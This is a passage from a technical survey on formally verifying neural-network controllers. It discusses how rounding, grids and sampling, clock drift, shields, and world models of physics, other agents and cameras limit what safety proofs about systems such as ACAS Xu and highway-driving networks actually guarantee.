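| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 16 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.8 hours |

Allowing for errors therefore adds little overhead, at least for networks of this size. In these examples, choosing the number of bits separately for each variable reduced the total number of bits by only 2% to 6% and made the code hardly any faster.

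### One definition for the proof and the program

A network usually exists in several versions, such as the program that trained it, an exported file and the verifier's copy. These may differ in details such as how they treat the edges of an image or the order of their inputs. A verifier can therefore prove something about one version that is false of another, even without any rounding.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having users define the network once, in Lean. The software can run this definition, train the network with it and prove theorems about it. Users can also switch between exact real numbers for mathematical proofs, intervals for bounding the output, and two models of rounding. One model calculates each step exactly and then rounds, and the other reproduces 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit. George and colleagues prove that these two models agree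 on the basic operations as long as every result is finite.

In one test, the bit-by-bit version in TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds to run part of a neural controller's training, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds or so that ordinary Python took. Ordinary use therefore relies on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers or on a graphics card. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks its proofs, cannot reason about either. For the graphics card, TorchLean specifies what each operation should compute and under what conditions, including the order of additions. Tests can support the claim that the card meets this specification, but they do not prove it.

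Some of the verification results also depend on the built-in numbers. On 30 robustness problems for a digit classifier, TorchLean's own methods certified at most six. An external program certified 13, but its results count only once Lean has checked them. George and colleagues describe the six as verified by Lean, yet the software calculated the bounds with the fast built-in numbers, so even these results assume that rounding did not invalidate the bounds.

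### What each repair leaves to trust

| Repair | What the proof covers | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting an error bound | Standard floating-point arithmetic, for every input within ε | A correct certifier program; no non-standard rounding on the hardware |
| Checking the code | The C program and its rounding | A correct verifier, compiler and mathematical library |
| Tolerating errors | Every controller with an error below δ | Correct limits on sensor and motor errors; a correct network verifier and code generator |
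| Sharing one definition | The network as defined in Lean | Built-in numbers and graphics cards that behave as described |

Some of these assumptions fail in common situations. Murray's machine-checked proof of the method assumes that the computer keeps very small numbers, but TensorFlow, a major machine learning library, replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so Murray avoided it in the experiments. An extension of the theory covers such replacements, but it has not been machine-checked. The method does not yet cover hardware that merges several operations into one. The certifier is also about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

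Teuber and colleagues account for rounding in the controller but not fully in their verifier, which relies on a tool called nnenum. Murray lists nnenum among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in their own calculations. The same weakness produced false certificates in other tools, although nobody has shown that it affected Teuber and colleagues' results.

For controllers, tolerating errors still seems the most promising of the four. A robot needs some tolerance for its sensors and motors anyway, and rounding usually takes up very little of it. In the corridor example, rounding in the 32-bit code used about 1/46,000 of the permitted speed error. An image classifier has no such tolerance, because its certificate has to hold right up to the stated distance. Its certifier therefore has to bound the rounding error itself, and at 16 bits neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN can yet do that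 tightly enough to certify anything.

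## What is lost when time and space are cut into steps?

Rounding in the eighth digit is a side effect of using a computer. Many proofs also use deliberate, much coarser rounding, to hundreds of feet and whole seconds, because an aircraft can be in infinitely many places at infinitely many moments and no program can try them all. A *grid* divides the range of each state variable into intervals, so every state falls into one of finitely many boxes, called *cells*. *Sampling* replaces continuous motion with a list of states at regular moments. The cells and the possible moves between them form a finite graph, so an algorithm can follow every path through it.

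### Covering a cell or rounding to it

Suppose the corridor robot has one-second cycles and always drives as fast as its rule allows, so v = p. The grid has cells one metre wide.

A verifier can *cover* each cell by allowing for every point inside it. In the cell from 3 to 4 metres, both p and v lie between 3 and 4, so the verifier can only establish that the distance after one second, p − v, lies between −1 and 1. The proof fails, although the robot would stop exactly at the obstacle. Covering is an over-approximation, so anything the verifier proves this way holds for the robot.

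The alternative is to round the controller's input. If the robot rounds its distance down to a whole metre, it drives at 3 metres per second everywhere in the cell from 3 to 4 metres and ends up between 0 and 1 metre from the obstacle. The proof then succeeds, but only for a robot that rounds down. A robot that rounded to the middle of the cell would drive at 3.5 metres per second from 3 metres away and crash.

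Rounding is much more practical than covering each cell because the verifier only has to run the controller once per cell, so the method works for a network of any size and with any kind of layer. Covering a cell requires a neural network verifier, which brings its own precision problems. But a network that is right at every grid point can still be wrong between them, so a proof by rounding applies only if the deployed system rounds in the same way.

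### Collisions in under a minute

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then compressed the table of an early prototype by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance between its own aircraft and another, the *intruder*, along with their directions and speeds. It advises a weak or strong left or right turn, or reports "clear of conflict".

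These networks became a standard test for verifiers, but most of the work concerned single decisions. One property, for example, is that the network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers proved properties of this kind with Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ten such properties, which make 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The first attempts at these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

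A sensible decision now does not rule out a collision a minute later, because the aircraft move and the system keeps changing its advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the whole closed loop. It assumes perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real conditions would be harder, so the system should at least be safe under these. The aircraft count as colliding if they are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

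The method works backwards from collisions. The program divides all colliding states into cells and calculates where the aircraft in each cell could have been one second earlier. It rounds those earlier states to the grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps only the states where a network would have given the advice that led to the collision. Then it goes back another second. If no earlier states remain, no flight of the rounded system leads to that cell. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a flight from a permitted start to a collision.

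Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety at all speeds, starting from 1.27 million cells. The program usually found a collision within a minute. When they replayed flights on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one case, an intruder at 1,113 feet per second approached an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. In a second, more worrying case, the system caused the collision. The starting positions in the paper imply that the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. The system steered its aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other.

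A third collision seems to come from the way an angle was encoded. As the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft, its direction changed from −180 to 180 degrees. These numbers are far apart but represent the same direction, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the angle a strong candidate for the cause. Using the angle's sine and cosine instead would remove the jump.

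### What simulation missed

An earlier evaluation simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. That figure cannot show whether the noise or the system caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran ran random simulations without noise, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but needed about 14 batches to find one when the aircraft started at different altitudes.

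| Speed in a collision (feet per second) | Most extreme case in simulation | Case found by working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest own aircraft, different altitudes | 343 | 964 |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 | 390 |

Someone relying on the simulations could have concluded that an aircraft flying at 500 feet per second was safe. Simulations can also hide collisions that the system itself causes. The usual measure compares the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents many and causes a few scores well.

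### A proof for very fast aircraft

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used smaller cells. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof failed for aircraft speeds between 950 and 1,000, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.

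This result is narrow, partly because 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 kilometres an hour) is faster than an airliner cruises. Bak and Tran also say that proving the rounded system safe does not prove the original one safe. The collisions carry over to the original system because Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, but nobody can replay a proof this way.

Julian and Kochenderfer earlier covered whole cells for a simpler system, Horizontal CAS. With both speeds fixed, this required 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds. But only the slower method covers the states between grid points, and it can also allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay.

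In the later paper *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) make rounding part of the deployed system. They compare the networks with the original table at every grid point and use a small correction table to store each point where a network is wrong, so the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. For Horizontal CAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of the points, and the whole system took up 4.76 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for a system that uses only tables.

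In flight, this version rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original design interpolated between points. Each of the two angles has only 41 grid values, on average 9 degrees apart. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the points in between to future work. Agreement with the table is also a different property from avoiding collisions. Because this version fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, it excludes the fast intruders that caused trouble for ACAS Xu.

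### Between two checks

Bak and Tran's program checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each close at 2,400 feet per second. The danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so the intruder crosses it in 0.42 seconds. If the aircraft are 1,200 feet apart at one check, they meet half a second later and are 1,200 feet apart again at the next check, so neither check detects the collision. If the checks are randomly timed relative to the meeting, they miss 58% of such head-on meetings.

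Because sampling leaves out everything that happens between checks, the proof does not rule out a collision there. The collisions that Bak and Tran found are still real, because aircraft that are too close at a check really are too close. The risk of missing a collision is greatest at the speeds in the proof. An aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more closes on any head-on intruder at least that fast, so the whole crossing can fit between two checks.

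Safety proofs often don't cover what happens between sampling moments. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) carefully accounts for rounding in the controller, its signal converters and the verifier itself, but its safety requirement applies only at the sampling moments.

The usual repair is to enlarge the sets used in the analysis. A crude version needs only the top speed. With one check a second, every moment is at most half a second from a check, and in that time the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 1,200 feet. So if they ever come within 500 feet of each other, they are within 1,700 feet at some check. Proving that they are never that close at a check therefore proves that they never come within 500 feet, even between checks. But the proof fails if the aircraft can pass 1,600 feet apart,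 which is safe. The extra distance falls to 120 feet with ten checks a second and to 12 feet with a hundred. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) gives a method whose error also shrinks in proportion to the length of the time step.

A better repair uses the shape of the path. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes how to draw the smallest convex shape around the sets of possible positions at two successive checks, then push its sides outward to allow for curved paths. At 1,200 feet per second, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second takes the aircraft less than 8 feet from the straight line between its positions at two successive checks, so pushing the sides out by 8 feet is enough. The shape still includes some impossible flights, because it connects every starting position with every final one. The analysis in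 *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) instead enlarges the starting set and the inputs, then proceeds step by step as before.

### Shorter steps can prove less

More frequent checks can ruin a proof on a fixed grid. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, steered by a neural network using camera images that a second network generated. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells to find those from which it was certain to stay on the runway.

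| Steering updates per second | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

A controller that updates more often normally steers better, so the fall must come from the analysis. After each step, the analysis has to round the set of possible positions up to whole cells. Suppose a vehicle drifts sideways by at most 1 centimetre per second, and the cells are 10 centimetres wide. After one step, however short, some possible positions lie just inside the next cell, so the analysis counts that whole cell as reachable. It therefore allows a drift of 10 centimetres per second at one step per second, and 10 metres per second at 100 steps per second.

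ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid this by replacing the network near each cell with a linear formula and an error band. A tool for continuous motion can then follow the aircraft through a longer step as the steering changes throughout. This gave a safe area of 84%. The result depends on the error bands being right, but network verifiers could not determine this for about 80% of the cells, even with time limits of up to 12 hours, and they found a few of the bands to be wrong. Widening the bands by 10% reduced the safe area only to 83%, but that figure is still more a promising estimate than a finished proof.

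### When whole seconds are enough

Sampling loses nothing for some requirements. Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli found a condition for this in 1992, which applies to systems whose behaviour is a series of timed events. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) explains how the condition works.

*A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem* (2010) gives the exact definition. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1. Round each event's time down if its fractional part is at most the threshold, and up otherwise. Suppose an alarm sounds at 0.3 seconds and the robot stops at 5.4. With a threshold of 0.5 the times become 0 and 5, and with a threshold of 0.35 they become 0 and 6. Checking in whole seconds is enough if two conditions hold:

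- If the system can produce a run, it can also produce every rounded version of that run.
- If every rounded version of a run meets the requirement, the run itself does too.

To prove this, suppose every run of the system in whole seconds meets the requirement, and take any run in real time. By the first condition, the system can also produce every rounded version of that run. These versions are runs in whole seconds, so they meet the requirement, and by the second condition the original run does too.

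The property "the robot stops at most 5 seconds after the alarm" satisfies the second condition. In the example, the robot takes 5.1 seconds to stop, and the version with times 0 and 6 reveals the violation. A robot that always brakes more than 0 but less than 1 second after an alarm fails the first condition. If the alarm sounds, no run in whole seconds fits that description, so a proof about what happens after an alarm would be vacuous.

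When the conditions hold, a proof can use whole-number time, and *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (2018) points out that the tools for this are much more efficient. But the conditions concern the timing of events, so they do not help with two aircraft that pass each other between checks. They also assume that all clocks run at the same rate.

### Clocks that drift

Puri showed in the late 1990s that a system can be safe with perfect clocks and unsafe with any drift, however small. Kordy, Langerak and Polderman (2010), in *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability*, explain this with a system that has two clocks, x and y. In one possible round, x starts at 1 and y at 0. After one second x reads 2, and the system resets it to 0. After another second y reads 2, and the system resets y to 0. x reads 1 again, and the next round begins. With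 perfect clocks the system never reaches its error state.

Now suppose y gains a tiny amount, ε, in the first half of the round. It reaches 2 slightly early, so x reads only 1 − ε when the next round begins. If this happens every round, x reads 0 after about 1/ε rounds, and the system can then reach the error state. If ε is a millionth of a second, this takes a million two-second rounds, or about 23 days. A smaller drift only postpones the failure, as a safety margin did with the creeping robot's crash.

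Kordy and colleagues then re-examined a protocol that keeps sound and video together. The video may run at most 15 milliseconds ahead of the sound or 150 behind. With perfectly regular streams that start together, the ordinary analysis found no possible error. When they let the clocks drift by any amount, however small, the video could lose synchronization, because one clock counts milliseconds, another times the video frames, and the protocol never resynchronizes them. If the clocks differ by one part in a million, a lag of 150 milliseconds builds up in about 42 hours. The protocol can therefore guarantee synchronization only for a limited playing time.

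Puri also gave an algorithm that finds every state a system can reach under arbitrarily small drift, so a verifier can check for this problem. The check is slower, taking 275 seconds for the synchronization error compared with 0.2 seconds for perfect clocks.

### What a finer grid guarantees

Bak and Tran proved that if one keeps halving the cells, their method eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original system. Suppose a flight ends in a collision, and so do all flights that start close enough to it and receive the same advice. Their final states fill a small region. Once the cells are small enough, one fits entirely inside this region, and every flight the program traces back from that cell ends in a real collision.

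The method may prove the rounded system safe and stop even though the original system still has a collision. A finer grid reduces this risk but does not remove it, because some states near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right" round to the wrong side however small the cells are. Fewer states are affected, but they still get the wrong advice. Halving the cell width in all five dimensions (two position coordinates, the heading and two speeds) also multiplies the number of cells by 32.

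Covering whole cells instead requires the system to have some margin, as with the δ-sat answers. No grid is fine enough to prove that a robot is safe if it stops exactly at the obstacle, but if it stops half a metre short, cells half a metre wide are small enough.

### A shield on a grid

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that might lead to an accident, so the controller can be an unverified network. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) computes shields on a grid for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives.

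For each cell and action, the tool computes which cells the robot might reach in the next step, from any point in the cell and under any permitted disturbance. It deletes the cells that touch an obstacle, then keeps deleting cells where every available action might lead to a deleted cell, until there are none left to delete. In the cells that remain, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell. While the robot drives, the shield rounds the robot's position to the cell that contains it. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because each permitted action is safe from every point in that cell.

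When time and space are cut into steps, the shield may forbid safe actions, and the tool may find no shield where one exists. Smaller cells make both problems less likely but take longer to process. Reducing the cells from 0.10 to 0.06 units wide, with similar reductions for the angles and actions, increased the preparation time from about 3 minutes to 19.

The robot sees only the obstacles in a square around it. On the coarsest grid this square has 400 cells, so covering every combination of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield for each cell and combine them as obstacles appear. Combining them takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, but in the model the robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. A physical robot would have to keep using its old shield in the meantime. This is safe as long as the obstacles stand still, because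 each shield treats everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle.

This proof, too, covers only the sampled moments, but the gap is much smaller than for the aircraft. The robot moves at most 0.05 units per step in any grid direction, including disturbances. This is less than the width of a cell, so the robot cannot drive through an obstacle between two checks, though it might clip a corner. In the model, the robot moves in a straight line during each step and turns only at the end. A robot turning continuously at its fastest rate would end up about 0.008 units from the modelled position. The permitted disturbance of 0.01 units covers that difference but leaves little room for other disturbances, such as a slippery floor.

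## What must a proof assume about physics, sensors and other agents?

The shield allows for a disturbance of up to 0.01 units, which assumes that the floor, the wheels and anything else missing from the equations together have no larger effect. Every proof about a physical machine needs assumptions like this, and these assumptions make up the proof's *world model*. A world model usually contains equations of motion, limits on disturbances and a rule for what other agents may do.

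Suppose the obstacle in the corridor is a person who may walk towards the robot at speed w, so that the distance shrinks at rate v + w. Nobody can write an equation for how a person will walk. The proof can instead cover every speed up to a limit, such as 1 metre per second:

for all w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, p − T(v + w) ≥ 0.

The proof assumes that w never exceeds 1, but does not depend on its exact value. The worst case is w = 1, so the controller must obey p − T(v + 1) ≥ 0. The person may then speed up, slow down or stop at any moment without invalidating the proof.

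The theorem assumes that a person walks at no more than 1 metre per second, so it does not apply to someone walking at 1.1. If the robot can reverse at no more than 1 metre per second, that person will catch it within 100 seconds, even if it starts 10 metres away and retreats at full speed. Raising the limit in the formula to 2 metres per second makes the proof fail, because no controller can keep a robot that slow away from a person walking at that speed.

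### A proof about following another car

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) presents a world model for highway driving and compares it with a simulator, highway-env. The simulator and a written specification came from the ABZ 2025 case study, a public challenge in which a neural network controls one car and has to avoid hitting the others.

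The model, written in differential dynamic logic, has two cars on a straight single lane. In each round, the other car picks any acceleration within its limits. The network's car then picks its own acceleration, or keeps its current one if it last chose less than T seconds ago. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion. Rounds can be arbitrarily short, so the other car may change its acceleration at any moment.

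Let x and v be the position and speed of the network's car, and y and w those of the car in front. L is the length of a car, B is the hardest that the front car can brake, and b is the braking that the network's car can always count on. If both cars brake now, the network's car stops in time provided that

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B).

Each fraction is a stopping distance. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the network's car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car needs 56.25, so the gap between them must be more than 33.75 metres. The gap must be 30 metres larger if the network's car holds its speed until its next turn to act, up to a second later, or 65 metres larger if it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for that second.

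Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, to prove that a controller that respects these distances, and otherwise brakes, never hits the front car, however long the trip. The proof holds for all values of the constants, so users can insert their own. A mirror-image theorem covers a car approaching from behind.

The theorem assumes that the car measures every position and speed exactly, that nobody reverses or exceeds the speed limit, and that the brakes always deliver at least b. If the road in the example were slightly damp and the brakes delivered 4.9 instead of 5, a 2% difference, the network's car would hit the front car at about 15 kilometres an hour if it had kept only the minimum gap.

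### Two networks that failed the check

The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues adapted their control envelope to these three choices and used a verifier called NCubeV to search for states where a crash is still avoidable but the network makes a forbidden choice. If there were no such states, the theorem would also apply to the network.

The networks supplied with the challenge could not be checked this way, because the simulator and the specification defined "brake" differently. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would "brake" by accelerating towards a new target of 15. Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator's settings and trained new networks.

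The first had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulations. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to find every region of states with a forbidden choice. Simulations started from those regions produced hundreds of crashes. The table combines results from the paper and from slides that Prebet and colleagues presented in June 2025.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
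| Crashes in 1,000 random simulations, ordinary traffic | 0 | not reported |
| Crashes in 1,000 random simulations, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Regions with forbidden choices | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in the first network's column. The network had not learned to brake in time because it rarely needed to in the simulator, where the other cars follow a formula that traffic researchers designed for studying congestion and almost never brake hard. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power, which the specification does not guarantee, and seemed to start from only a small part of the permitted states.

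For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made the front car start an emergency stop with 15% probability at every control step, and began most training runs in states where a crash was possible but avoidable. They also assumed full braking power. This network passed its 1,000 random tests with a hard-braking front car, but it failed the verification too. The crash counts for the two networks are not comparable, since the second check took in up to five cars, and none of them are accident rates, because the verifier had picked the starting states. They do show how little 1,000 clean simulations can prove. (A shield prevented every crash in the first network's random tests.)

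### The model against the simulator

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a hard-braking front car, the car crashed even when it braked as the theorem requires. These collisions came from the simulator's arithmetic, which moves the cars in small jumps, and they disappeared with 100 jumps per second instead of 10. Prebet and colleagues call them "Euler crashes", after the method of calculation. In almost all of these cases, the crash caused by the network itself remained.

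The model and the simulator differed about what the actions do, how other drivers behave and how cars move. The simulator also produced speeds outside the range the model allows. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers, which seems right given these results. They treated their own model as correct because it follows the written specification, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong. They did not compare the model or the simulator with real traffic. They proved a theorem about idealized cars, and neither network satisfied its conditions.

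### What might a camera see?

The highway network receives positions and speeds as numbers. A controller with a camera receives pixels, so its proof needs a set of images for every state, such as all the images the camera might deliver 20 metres from an obstacle. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, estimates that there are about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Including all of them in the set for every state would be useless, because some show an empty road, and no controller can brake for an obstacle that isn't in the picture. But no formula defines the set of images a camera could capture on a given road. Researchers therefore replace the camera in the proof with something they can write down.

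One replacement is a neural network that draws the images. In an early example, *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained a network on 10,000 simulated pictures of a lane marking to draw a 16-by-16-pixel image for any distance and angle to the line. A second network estimated the distance from the image. They then used a δ-complete solver to check whether the estimate was always within 25 centimetres of the true distance. In 208 hours, the solver proved this for 218 of 400 cells of distances and angles, found errors in 56 and could not decide 126.

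The guarantee covers exactly one drawn image for each distance and angle in the 218 cells. It does not cover the 10,000 training pictures, because the drawings only resemble them. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling the result correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is the network that draws the images.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a closed loop in which a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle. Its image generator takes the car's state and a few physical quantities such as the lighting, each with a lower and an upper limit. Earlier generators used random numbers with no physical meaning to vary the images, so nobody could tell which conditions a proof covered.

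They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With 32-by-32-pixel colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The controller probably did not cause many of the failures. In about 32% of the starting states, the car is too close to the obstacle to stop in time even at the model's strongest braking, 7.93 metres per second squared.

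For the 4,677 cells, the guarantee covers every image the generator can produce within the stated conditions, even if the lighting changes 20 times a second. It does not cover the camera's own images. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the generated images scored 0.823 against simulated frames not used to train the generator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links the two. They also settled all 10,000 cells of a greyscale version, but with an older generator whose images were less realistic, scoring 0.449.

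The researchers also simplified the controller to make it easier to verify. Its original perception network used attention, the mechanism in transformers, which is hard to verify. In ten hours on a graphics processor, the method proved 10 cells with that network and 120 with a simpler one. The simpler network's average distance error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) returns to one image per state, which removes realistic variation in the images along with the unrealistic variation.

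### Images from geometry

If the camera looks at a flat object of known shape, geometry can replace the learned generator. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for objects such as stop signs and runway markings. It describes the object as a set of polygons and uses the standard pinhole camera equations to calculate which pixels the object fills from any *pose*, meaning the camera's position and orientation. A neural network then estimates the pose from the image.

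To bound the network's error, they test it on the calculated image at every point of a grid of poses. Let ε be the largest error on the grid, let η be the greatest distance from any pose to the nearest grid point, and let k be the most the estimate can change per unit of change in the pose. For a pose between grid points, the error is at most

ε + η + kη.

The grid point may be up to η from the true pose, the estimate at the grid point may be wrong by up to ε, and the estimate may change by up to kη between the two poses. The total error is therefore at most ε + η + kη, which is 6 centimetres when ε = 3 centimetres, η = 1 centimetre and k = 2. The published bound replaces η with η + δ, where δ allows for nearby poses that fill exactly the same pixels.

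This guarantee covers black-and-white images of one known object, seen from a limited range of poses and fully in view, so it excludes a stop sign half hidden by a branch. Only a limited amount of the image may differ from the calculated one. Within these limits, this camera model is the most convincing one because its images follow from optics and measurements that somebody can check. But it works only where the relevant part of the world is a flat shape with known dimensions. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also uses geometry to bound the images for each state, and tests its method on standard control exercises.

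### Too narrow or too wide

A world model that is too narrow leaves out something that can happen in reality. The proof is still correct, but the coverage premise is false, and the verifier's output doesn't reveal this. For example, when Prebet and colleagues checked the second network with up to five cars, they assumed that every car further ahead was faster than the one behind it. This excludes a front car that hits the back of a traffic jam and stops faster than any brake could manage.

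A model that allows for such a crash soon includes too many behaviours to be useful. If the front car can stop instantly, the required gap in the example grows from 33.75 to 90 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would fill it. If the model also lets them cut in at any distance, no controller is safe and the proof fails. Even when the cars in front and behind both behave well, the controller may have no permitted action if both are close, because the safe response to the car in front is to brake and the safe response to the car behind is to accelerate. The two theorems avoid this problem because each considers only one other car.

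People notice the second kind of mistake much sooner, because a failed proof or a car that won't move is obvious. This tempts them to tighten the assumptions until the proof succeeds. One model can also make both mistakes. The model in the braking study is too wide because it allows lighting that flickers 20 times a second, and too narrow because it probably includes no images with a raindrop on the lens.

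### Limits learned from data

A middle option is to set the limit on perception error statistically, from measurements. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called conformal prediction to bound how far the perception system's estimate can be from the truth, without modeling images.

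Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value. The proof then uses that recorded value as a fixed limit and covers every error up to it.

If most of the large errors occur in a few places, such as near a corner of a racetrack, a single limit for all states is looser than necessary elsewhere. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions, each with its own limit. The regions share the permitted 5% chance of failure, so five regions might get 1% each.

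They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. To compare methods, they added up the widths of the ranges of possible positions over 90 steps. The total was 4.36 with seven regions, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose limits vary over time. With only two regions it was at least 9.5, so the choice of regions matters a great deal. The seven-region analysis took 256 hours, about five times as long as the earlier method. On a small racing car with a laser scanner, the guaranteed distance from the wall rose only slightly, from 20 centimetres to 21.

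The guarantee applies to new runs that resemble the recorded ones, with the same controller, range of starting positions and amount of blur, rather than to a particular set of images. Geng and colleagues present the blur as a change in conditions. It was a change from the sharp images used to train the network, but not from the runs that set the limits, which were as blurred as the test runs. The 95% guarantee no longer applies if there is fog that was absent from the recordings.

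### What does "with 99% confidence" mean for the conclusion?

A premise that holds with 99% probability turns "the car never crashes" into "at least 99% of runs have no crash". The true rate may be much better, since an error above the limit may not cause a crash, but the proof doesn't establish that. For a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, the theorem allows an average of ten crashes a day. If trips are independent and each has exactly a 99% chance of meeting the premise, the chance that 100 trips in a row all meet it is 37%. The guarantee also covers a fixed number of steps, whereas the highway theorem covers a trip of any length.

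Greater confidence takes more data. By the ranking argument, a failure probability of α requires at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 99 runs for 99% confidence and 999,999 for one failure in a million. With this minimum number of runs, the limit is the largest error in any of them. If seven regions share the one-in-a-million failure probability equally, the minimum rises to about seven million runs.

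At that point the proof adds little to the headline figure. If 999,999 recorded runs all end without a crash, the same ranking argument shows, without a world model, that the chance of the next run being the first to crash is at most one in a million. Proofs were supposed to avoid the need for testing on this scale. Hsieh cites an estimate that showing autonomous cars match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

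The analysis is more useful for finding out which errors the controller can tolerate. Hsieh does this for a lane-following car, a robot that drives between rows of corn and a formation of drones. The safety proof first determines how wrong the perception system may be in each state, and simulations then estimate how often the actual system stays within those limits. Hsieh's proofs state separately the claim that the model covers the real surroundings, and only that claim rests on sampling. If engineers replace the camera or the perception network, they only have to repeat the measurements, because the rest of the proof still holds.

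## What happens when words such as "harm" become predicates?

Many safety requirements contain words such as "harm", "similar" or "confidential". People have to judge when these words apply, whereas engineers can measure the error in a camera's distance estimate because distance has a true value. In a formula, each such word becomes a *predicate*, a symbol that is true of some things and false of others. A solver uses only what the formulas and facts specify about that symbol, so renaming Harm to P17 throughout would not change any verdict.

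### "Looks the same to a person"

A robust image classifier should give the same answer for two pictures that look the same to a person. The usual encoding replaces "looks the same" with "no pixel changes by more than ε". *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still uses this definition. For a classifier f and an image x, it requires that for every image x′,

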